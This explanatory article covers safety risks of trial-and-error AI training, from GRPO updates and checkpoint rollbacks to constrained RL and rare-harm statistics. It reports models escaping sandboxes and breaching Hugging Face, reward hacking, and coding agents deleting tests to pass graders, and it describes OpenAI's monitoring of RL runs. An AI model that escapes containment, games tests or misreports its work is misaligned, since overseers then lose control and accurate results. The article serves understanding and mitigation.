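# Safety implications of repeated trial-and-error training in AI development

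## What trial and error means in AI training

Companies that build large AI models rely on trial and error at several scales. During training, a model makes a very large number of attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also keep whole rounds of training that turn out well and rewind or abandon the others. After release, the faults that people find in one model shape how companies build the next. Trial and error becomes a safety problem when an error does lasting damage or nobody notices it.

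### How developers build a large model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and predicts each token from those before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and changes the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, and it should fall as training continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the product of this stage a "base model", which generally does not yet suit any specific practical use. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to adapt it.

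Few developers publish accounts of this process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models released with their data, logs and intermediate versions. The team trained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and then on about 1.9 trillion more in a "mid-training" stage that used longer and more carefully chosen material. Because pretraining used most of the computing power, the team first ran small experiments to settle its main choices, such as how far each training step should move the parameters.

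Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, though the K2 Team put it last. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes supervised fine-tuning as further training on a smaller, high-quality set of instructions paired with responses. In both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model makes a guess and an algorithm corrects it, but the training data already contains the right answer.

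In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from correct answers supplied to it. Each attempt, called a rollout, is one complete try at a training task, from the prompt to the final answer or action. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) identify the method's two most distinctive features as trial-and-error search and delayed reward, which means that an action may lead to a reward only many steps later.

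Sutton and Barto's account also explains why RL involves failure. A learner collects high rewards by repeating actions that have worked, but it can discover such actions only by trying ones it has not taken before. They point out that a learner that only repeats or only explores fails at the task. Developers can therefore make failed attempts rarer or less harmful, but they cannot eliminate them and still use RL. They accept the failures because RL can produce behaviour for which nobody has a good example to copy.

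The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following (including knowing when not to answer). Each copy acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the copies into one model, tested it, found gaps, and did a final round of supervised fine-tuning to address them.

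The tests in that sequence are evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Their scores are meant to help people decide what to do next, whereas training uses a grader's scores to change the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. A model that has passed its evaluations often goes through this stage before public release. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic has also said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to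 Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

### Three loops

Trial and error happens in three nested loops. The attempt loop repeats within a training run, a single continuous process of training a model. The project loop repeats within a company as it starts, rewinds and abandons runs. The industry loop repeats each time a company releases a model and others learn from what happens.

In the attempt loop, the trial is a single attempt, and the grader detects any error. An automatic grader can do this as soon as the attempt ends. Developers then throw away what the attempt produced, but its score may already have changed the model. An attempt is therefore called "discarded" if nobody keeps what it produced, whether or not it influenced later training. The same term applies to checkpoints and runs.

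A grader detects only what it checks for, so OpenAI has put a separate monitoring system over its most advanced RL runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed through the system the records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the live incident because OpenAI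 already knew what had happened.

In the project loop, a trial is a training run or part of one. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model they can return to later. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent loss and, if it had stayed too high for ten steps in a row, restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. When that did not help, engineers went back further, which they did 40 times while pretraining the largest model. The longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or roughly 141 billion tokens of training at 33.6 million tokens a step.

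In one stretch of that run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six replays that reached it. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point. New spikes then appeared a little further on, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. These restarts and rollbacks did not require anyone to know why the loss had jumped. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts, so that repeated failure at one step would bring in an engineer.

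Rewinding also leaves some training problems out of the finished model's history. *K2-Horizon* counts 267 episodes of spiking loss in the first phase of pretraining, but 184 of them were on branches that the team later erased, so the finished model's history includes only 83.

Behavioural faults take longer to find than a jump in the loss because they show up only when somebody looks for them. *Putting up Bumpers*, a strategy essay from Anthropic, proposes a loop for finding and correcting misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developers did not intend. Developers audit the model at several points during fine-tuning. If they see warning signs, they look for the probable cause, rewind training as far as necessary, and train again using what they have learned. The essay gives the example of Claude 3.7, where evaluations of partly trained versions found signs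 of reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend), and changes to the fine-tuning removed some of it. The diagnosis matters because retraining with the cause still in place could bring the fault back.

In the industry loop, the trial is a released model. Users, outside researchers and attackers may notice an error, as may the developer through its own monitoring. This can happen at any time, because a fault can go unnoticed until someone happens upon the conditions that trigger it. In iterative deployment, developers deliberately release systems in stages and use the failures they observe to correct the next stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly lists monitoring after release and lessons from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments. A company has limited ability to discard a model after release. It can withdraw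 a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters it has published, as the K2 Team did with all six of its models. Even withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it.

Companies can also learn of each other's errors before any release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing, prompted a wave of admissions of similar misalignment. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal models and systems, which can include checkpoints and training data. If the arrangement works, outsiders will catch some errors in the project loop that would otherwise be found only in the industry loop, where they do more harm.

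### Four kinds of error

People in this field use "error" to mean different things. One is a wrong answer, which is an output that fails the task, such as a false statement or a bug fix that leaves the bug in place. A wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it.

A harmful action changes something outside the model's answer, so deleting the attempt does not undo the change. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

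An unwanted trait is a tendency that a model acquires in training and that persists from one attempt to the next. It can be an ordinary defect. For example, two of the smaller K2 models became prone to repeating themselves in loops after long training on extended tasks, and the team added a brief extra stage to fix this.

Finally, the developer can make a wrong decision about what to train on, how to score it, when to stop or whether to release. When the K2 Team applied its RL recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding instead. Unwanted traits often result from decisions like this. Anthropic writes that misalignment, when it appears, generally seems to follow from understandable errors in training strategy. This is the company's judgement of its own models, and it dates from the time of Claude 3.7, well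 before the incidents of 2026.

A single event can be all four, as a coding agent shows. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, as well as writing text. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build the training tasks by taking a public software project as it was before somebody fixed a known fault and giving the agent a description of the fault. The reward depends on running tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Known ways to cheat include deleting or altering tests.

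Suppose the agent cannot find the fault and deletes the files containing the failing tests, and the grader counts the absence of failures as a pass. The answer gets a perfect score but is wrong, because the fault is still there. Whether the deletion is also a harmful action depends on where it happens. It does no harm in a throwaway copy of the project, but it may destroy somebody's work in a company's working files. Training then reinforces the deletion just as it would reinforce a real solution. If this happens often enough, the model acquires a trait that it can carry into settings where the files do matter. All of this results from somebody's decision to let the agent alter the tests and to use a grader that could not distinguish a missing test from a passed one. The company may make further wrong decisions if it mistakes the inflated scores for progress.

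An agent can also submit a correct repair by illegitimate means, such as looking up the published fix and copying it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can verify whether a repair passes but not whether the agent arrived at it through legitimate engineering. Better tests would catch more wrong answers but still miss the copying, so developers have to change the environment to stop it. The developers of Xiaomi's MiMo models did this after they noticed a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), they had a separate agent attack the training environments and kept closing the gaps it found until it could find no more.

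Observers cannot always tell which kind of error an agent has made from its behaviour alone. An agent may delete a file because it misread an instruction or because deletion has been rewarded before, and Anthropic acknowledges that behavioural tests do not clearly distinguish mistakes from intentional patterns of bad behaviour.

### The safety questions

A failed attempt can change the model or the world around it, and either effect may remain after the developer discards the attempt. Researchers use the term safe exploration for learning by trial while avoiding attempts that cause unacceptable harm. How far that is possible depends on how much of the harm one can foresee without making the attempt.

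A second difficulty is that if developers test for a dangerous capability only after training has produced it, the model may have used it in training or internal deployment before anyone knew it was there. Some developers assume that capability grows with effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and space their tests accordingly. The remaining questions are what late testing misses and whether more frequent testing would find it.

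Trial and error can tolerate many failures during development if the developer can try again after each one. Before a critical try, an attempt whose failure would be unrecoverable, the developer needs grounds for confidence that it will succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI acknowledges that making one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

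## How reinforcement learning uses failed attempts

Training has usually used a failed attempt by the time a developer deletes it. Reinforcement learning compares the attempt with others at the same task and makes its steps less likely to recur. Abandoned training runs also influence later ones, because engineers use what they learned from one run to plan the next.

### One update, step by step

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which "policy" is the RL term for the model being trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and published the calculation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero is the simpler case because DeepSeek trained it from a base model with RL alone.

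An update starts from a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem. The model makes a group of attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. A program then scores each attempt. R1-Zero's grader compared the final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and also checked the format of the response.

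The training program next works out the advantage of each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other results give other weights:

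| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A failure counts seven times as much on a question the model got right in seven of eight attempts as on one it got right in only one of eight. A rare success gets the same extra weight.

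Finally, the program adjusts the model. For every token in every attempt, it calculates the parameter change that would make the token more likely in that position. It multiplies this change by the attempt's advantage and averages the results over the batch. A negative advantage reverses the change, so the tokens of a wrong attempt become less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters less than subtracting the mean. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compared three versions of the calculation, including one without the division, and found that they performed about equally well. Without the subtraction, however, a wrong attempt with a reward of 0 would have no influence.

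Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. A wrong attempt may contain fifty sound steps and one slip in arithmetic, and the update makes all of them less likely. The method still works because sound steps also appear in correct attempts, where the update makes them more likely, and over many attempts the increases outweigh the decreases. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is meant to be more precise. It uses a second model, trained to predict partway through an attempt how well it will end. DeepSeek avoided this because the second model is usually about as large as the first, and because its predictions are unreliable when later steps in an attempt revise earlier ones.

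Two safeguards keep a single batch from changing the model too much. The first, clipping, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model made the attempt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 0.2 as the default clipping setting in most algorithms. At that setting, a correct attempt stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, and a wrong attempt stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. The second safeguard penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't limit how far the model could eventually move. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

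Failures are less informative than successes. Lowering the probability of a wrong step raises the probability of the alternatives, most of which may also be wrong. Some failures are also misleading. Developers cap the length of an attempt, and a model that reaches the cap in the middle of sound reasoning gets the same low reward as one that reasoned badly. In the DAPO experiments, leaving these cut-off attempts out of the update raised the model's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

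### Groups with no effect

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the drift penalty, such a group has no effect on the model, although it took as much computing to produce as any other. The advantages depend only on the scores, so a group in which every attempt passed by cheating makes cheating neither more nor less likely.

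As a model improves, more groups contain only correct attempts, so each batch has fewer useful questions and the updates become noisier. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, in which the program keeps drawing new questions and attempting them, discards every group that is all right or all wrong, and updates the model only when it has a full batch of mixed groups. DAPO added its techniques one at a time, and dynamic sampling, added last, brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME. The order may have affected the size of the gain, since each technique was tested on top of the earlier ones.

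Dynamic sampling means making more attempts than training will use. *DAPO* argued that this need not slow training down, because the longest attempts in a batch take up most of the time anyway, and its model reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a model for business use, introduced a more efficient version that cut the time for each training step by 53%.

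Khatri and colleagues used a simpler filter that drops uniform groups without replacing them. They also permanently removed any question that the model had answered correctly at least 90% of the time, since a question that has become easy usually stays easy. Both changes raised the performance at which they expected training to plateau. However, if later training made the model worse at the removed questions, researchers could not see the decline in its training scores.

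Filtering also affects what a model learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for making the same number of attempts at every question. Hard questions then tend to produce all-wrong groups and easy ones all-correct groups, so training concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. For example, if a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no correct answers, so DAPO will usually discard the group. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes varying the number of attempts to suit the question. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps groups of 16 and instead increases the advantage of the rare correct answers to hard questions, which doesn't help when a group has none.

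### Training only on successes

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a model's attempts. The developer has the model make several attempts at each question, keeps the correct ones, and uses them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the model learns to imitate those two, and the other six have no direct effect on it.

DeepSeek used both methods on R1. After a first stage of RL, it sampled several responses to each question in a large reasoning set and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. When a fixed rule could not judge an answer, another DeepSeek model compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed responses that mixed languages or were hard to read. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks and fine-tuned a model on the combined set.

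When all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, they have almost no effect under GRPO, but rejection sampling gives the model eight examples to imitate. Rejection sampling also lets developers inspect and filter the examples before any of them affects the model, as DeepSeek did for readability. GRPO uses the scores directly in the update, so developers who want to filter attempts have to do it while training is running. However, rejection sampling does not directly suppress a common mistake and can only make it less likely by training the model on better examples.

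Neither method can learn from a question on which every attempt fails.

### Exploration

In GRPO, the model produces all the attempts itself, so a useful behaviour has to occur by chance before training can strengthen it. Developers can make this more likely by having the model make more attempts at each question or by keeping the attempts varied.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested the first approach with groups of 8 to 2,048 attempts. They sorted mathematics questions by how often a base model solved them. Easy questions were those the base model got right in 30% to 60% of attempts, and hard questions were those it got right at most once in 16 attempts. For both sets, the best group size grew with the computing budget and then levelled off. Extra attempts on easy questions mainly made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve. On hard questions,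 they helped the model find rare solutions and learn to solve more of the problems.

More attempts stopped helping beyond a certain point. In one set of runs that tested groups of up to 2,048 attempts, groups of 512 gave the best results, and on hard questions the benefit levelled off sooner. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is expected when the base model and the set of questions stay the same. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size made almost no difference, but they compared only groups of 8 to 32 and held the total number of attempts per batch constant. They thought larger batches might show clearer differences.

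A model's answers tend to lose variety as training goes on. In early runs for DAPO, the model soon gave nearly identical answers to some questions. DAPO attributes part of the problem to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 20% more would take it past 1. Clipping therefore mainly held back unusual choices. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% but kept the lower one at 20%, because a looser lower limit would have let failed attempts drive the probability of some tokens to zero, and later successes can't restore a token that never appears.

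Developers can also reward variety directly, but the right amount depends on how hard the questions are. Cheng and colleagues found that a bonus for varied output kept the model exploring on easy questions. On hard questions, the same bonus could make responses longer and more random until training became unstable, so the team turned it off.

Much of what RL strengthens is already present in the base model. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and says this enabled it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Selection can still change behaviour substantially. DeepSeek counted words that suggest a model is checking its own work, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent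 early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model acquires different forms of reflection at different stages. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, which may have contributed by giving the model more room to reconsider.

It is not settled whether RL can teach a model to do things its base model could not. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported that the trained model used solution strategies its base model lacked. But a strategy that never appears in a limited sample from the base model may still have had a small probability, and RL makes enough attempts to find many such strategies.

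### How many attempts developers make

At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Even if nine out of ten had been correct, more than half a million would have failed.

Rare behaviour matters for safety when a model makes millions of attempts during training. In a run of about 5.3 million attempts, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 530 times if its probability stayed constant. A test of 1,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of missing it. If the behaviour earned high rewards, training could make it common before anyone had seen it in a test.

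R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI training). Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the computing DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computing for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Their own largest run lasted 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's.

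Other published runs are much smaller. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent that trained for 140 steps and 750 GPU-hours. The agent's developers report that an earlier system needed 1,900 steps and 6.8 times as many attempts to reach comparable results. They credit more detailed grading, which provided more information per attempt. The comparison is their own, but it suggests that better graders can both catch more errors and reduce the number of failures that training requires.

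The number of attempts is a poor indicator of how much a model does in each one. An attempt at a mathematics problem is a single piece of text. In the agent experiments in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), models made only 8 attempts at each task, but the largest model could take up to 100 steps and 20 minutes per attempt. Each step gives an agent another chance to affect something outside the training run.

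Large systems also make it harder to trace an attempt to a particular version of the model. To keep their processors busy, Khatri and colleagues had some of them produce attempts continuously while others updated the model. The processors producing attempts switched to new parameters as soon as these were available, even in the middle of an attempt, so an attempt could begin under one version of the model and end under another. An investigator looking for the checkpoint that produced a harmful action might find that several had contributed to it.

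### Discarded models and abandoned runs

When developers rewind a run to an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 Team did during pretraining, they undo the parameter changes made since that checkpoint. But a discarded model can still influence its successor if the developer keeps its attempts.

DeepSeek built R1 this way. It first had R1-Zero answer several thousand questions, kept the correct and readable answers, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned the original base model on these answers. After a stage of RL, it used the resulting model to produce the 600,000 correct responses described above, then fine-tuned the original base model on those. A final stage of RL produced R1. Each return to the base model discarded the trained parameters, but fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the effects of the earlier training.

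R1-Zero reached 77.9% accuracy on AIME. After the first restart, the model fine-tuned on R1-Zero's rewritten answers reached 59.0%, although it followed instructions much better. Further RL raised its AIME accuracy to 74.0%.

Going back to a clean checkpoint is therefore not enough to remove an unwanted trait if the new training data comes from the model that had it. R1-Zero tended to mix languages, and the problem came up again during R1's training even though DeepSeek had filtered and translated the answers it kept. But DeepSeek thinks the mixing may stem from the Chinese and English text in the base model's own training data, in which case it would have returned anyway. This case therefore does not show how often traits pass on through training data generated by an earlier model.

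Researchers also learn from abandoned runs and apply the lessons to later ones. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study, mostly on runs other than the largest. They changed one feature of the training method at a time and compared the results after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some designs became unstable beyond that point. They continued only the stable ones. One experiment addressed small rounding differences between the program that produced attempts and the program that updated the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the expected accuracy plateau from 52% to 61%.

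Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better in short training runs did worse with more computing power. Developers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong method by projecting each method's results to a larger scale, but they still need some long runs to check the projections.

### Computing spent on experiments

Companies rarely reveal how much of their computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has estimated that share for OpenAI in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimate with figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. A "final training run" here means one that produced a released model.

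| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

This 90% of OpenAI's spending includes basic research, using models to produce training data, small experiments to test ideas, and models that OpenAI never released. Many of these experiments did what they were meant to do, so it would be wrong to count the whole 90% as spending on failures.

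The estimates are also uncertain. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the estimate, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. These ranges give a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the general finding does not depend on the exact numbers.

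The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, whose compute Denain and Wu could estimate only within a wide range. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because they could not subtract the related research spending. They also point out that money is an imperfect measure of computation. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the cost.

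The amounts have grown since 2024. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing at about $9 billion for 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds, roughly three times its 2025 computing budget. That total does not show how much will go to experiments.

Published accounts of individual models often leave out preliminary and discarded runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually explicit about this omission. It lists 763 GPU-hours for the RL run behind the released model and states that its figures exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. DeepSeek's cost table for R1 totals $294,000 and covers the RL for R1-Zero and R1 and the preparation of fine-tuning data. It has no entry for the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model.

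Denain and Wu note that discussions of computing thresholds often refer only to the final training run. A threshold defined that way can show how much computing went into a released model, but it reveals little about how many other models the company trained along the way or what they could do.

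## Attempts that have effects outside the training run

Discarding a harmful attempt or giving it a low score does not undo its effects outside the training run. The harm can happen well before the grader scores the attempt. For example, if an agent sent a message, the recipient may already have read it.

### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes clear that safe exploration concerns harm that arises from the learning process. A system that is harmless once trained can therefore still have explored unsafely during training.

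*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an agent must try new actions to learn, and that these are the actions whose consequences it understands least. In a video game, the worst result is a lost life or a low score, but a robot helicopter can crash into someone's property, and an agent may end up in a situation it cannot get out of.

Common exploration methods don't account for this danger. Some occasionally pick an action at random, and others treat untried actions as probably good. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated methods might be worse, since a coherent bad plan can do more damage than scattered random actions. Their concern applies to language-model agents, which explore by carrying out connected plans over many steps.

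Agents can often avoid danger with very little prior knowledge. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. A language model starts with some knowledge of this kind, because its pretraining text describes many dangerous actions. But a model that can describe a danger may not avoid it when a risky action earns a higher reward.

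Engineers can write some protections by hand. For example, a robot helicopter's software can take over from the learned controller and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works if the designers can list in advance the few things that might go wrong, which is harder for an agent that runs a power grid or works freely on a computer.

Another approach is to let the agent explore only where its worst action would be recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or a second controller has time to rescue it. The sandbox around a coding agent is likewise meant to keep its mistakes recoverable. Developers can also start from demonstrations of good behaviour and limit how far the agent departs from them. The drift penalty in GRPO has a similar effect where developers use it.

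### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually state the problem mathematically by giving the agent's actions costs as well as rewards. The cost measures harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) then defines the aim of training as follows:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward in an attempt, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. There may be several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways an attempt might go, weighted by probability.

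A limit on average harm still permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 0.1 units of harm per attempt. One policy causes exactly 0.1 units every time, perhaps by wasting a little shared computing power. Another causes a million units in one attempt out of every ten million and none in the rest. Both average 0.1 units per attempt, so both satisfy the limit.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the standard problem as limiting the mean cost. Amodei and colleagues list alternatives that include optimising for the worst case, keeping the probability of a very bad result small, and penalising variation. A penalty on variation would distinguish the two policies above, because the first has a standard deviation of zero and the second about 316.

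To use such a penalty, developers have to estimate the variation from attempts. Each R1-Zero update used 512 attempts. If a disaster happens once in ten million attempts, a batch of that size has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of containing one. In almost every batch, the second policy would appear harmless and show no variation.

Discounting can also make long attempts by agents look safer than they are. The standard formula multiplies a harm by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that passes before it occurs. With a factor of 0.99, harm that occurs 100 steps into an attempt counts for only 37% of its size.

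*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the limit at zero when the agent must never enter an unsafe state. Costs cannot be negative in this formulation, so they average zero only if harm has no chance of occurring, which removes the problem with averages. Any higher limit permits some violations, and somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. The amount of violation that agents needed to make progress also varied widely between tasks, from well below 1 in some simpler environments to around 10 in a task called PointPush and around 17 in the hardest navigation environments. A limit chosen for one task may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

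Even a limit of zero applies only to the policy that training is meant to produce. It does not by itself restrict the policies the agent tries during training, and an agent that hasn't yet learned which actions count toward the limit may have to take them to find out.

Two theoretical results from 2026 address safety during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers reinforcement learning guided by people's judgements. Its algorithm makes a cautious estimate of how much room the current policy has before it reaches each safety limit, then keeps the update small enough to use no more than half of that room. Under the proof's assumptions, the probability that every policy tried during training stays within the limits is at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is the chance of failure allowed at each. To keep the overall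 chance of failure to 1% over 10,000 updates, δ would have to be one in a million. The guarantee includes the first policy, so training has to start with a model that is already within the limits.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations in an early phase, while the algorithm is making the estimates it needs. The total size of these violations has a known bound, and with high probability none occur afterwards. The bound on the length of the early phase grows with the square of the number of states, or situations the agent can be in, so doubling the number of states quadruples the bound. That may be manageable for a small, well-defined problem. For a language model, almost every distinct stretch of text is a separate state, and the early phase could outlast any real training run.

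Under either proof, if the limit applies to expected cost, a policy can stay within it throughout training and still cause a rare disaster, because expected cost is an average.

### Rare harm over many attempts

Harm that is rare in any single attempt becomes likely over a large training run. If each attempt has a probability p of causing harm, N attempts cause Np harms on average. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives the results for an agent that takes one harmful action per million attempts.

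| Attempts | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5.3 million (about as many as R1-Zero made) | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of completing ten million attempts without any harm is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the chance of any harm below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the rate to about one per billion attempts.

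No practical test could confirm a rate that low. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one per billion, a developer would have to observe about three billion attempts without any harm, 300 times as many as in the run itself. Confidence in such a rate has to come from knowing what the agent can affect. For example, an agent that cannot send email will not send a harmful one, however many attempts it makes.

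The figures also depend on what counts as one chance to do harm. If the rate were one harm per million actions and each attempt contained 100 actions, ten million attempts would cause about 1,000 harms.

Real attempts are not independent, because they share a model, software and a network. This does not change the expected number of harms, but it can make many of them happen at once. Suppose harm comes only in bursts of 1,000, when a sandbox fault exposes many attempts together. An expected total of ten harms then means roughly a 1% chance of a burst and a 99% chance of no harm. In that case, a long record without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because most developers would have a clean record until a very large failure occurred.

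Penalties should make harmful actions rarer as the model learns, but experiments with video games have shown that penalties alone may not be enough.

### Blocking actions before they happen

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn without taking a single catastrophic action, which they defined as one that a human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Ordinary RL cannot meet that standard without prior knowledge, because the agent learns to avoid an action only by trying it or something similar.

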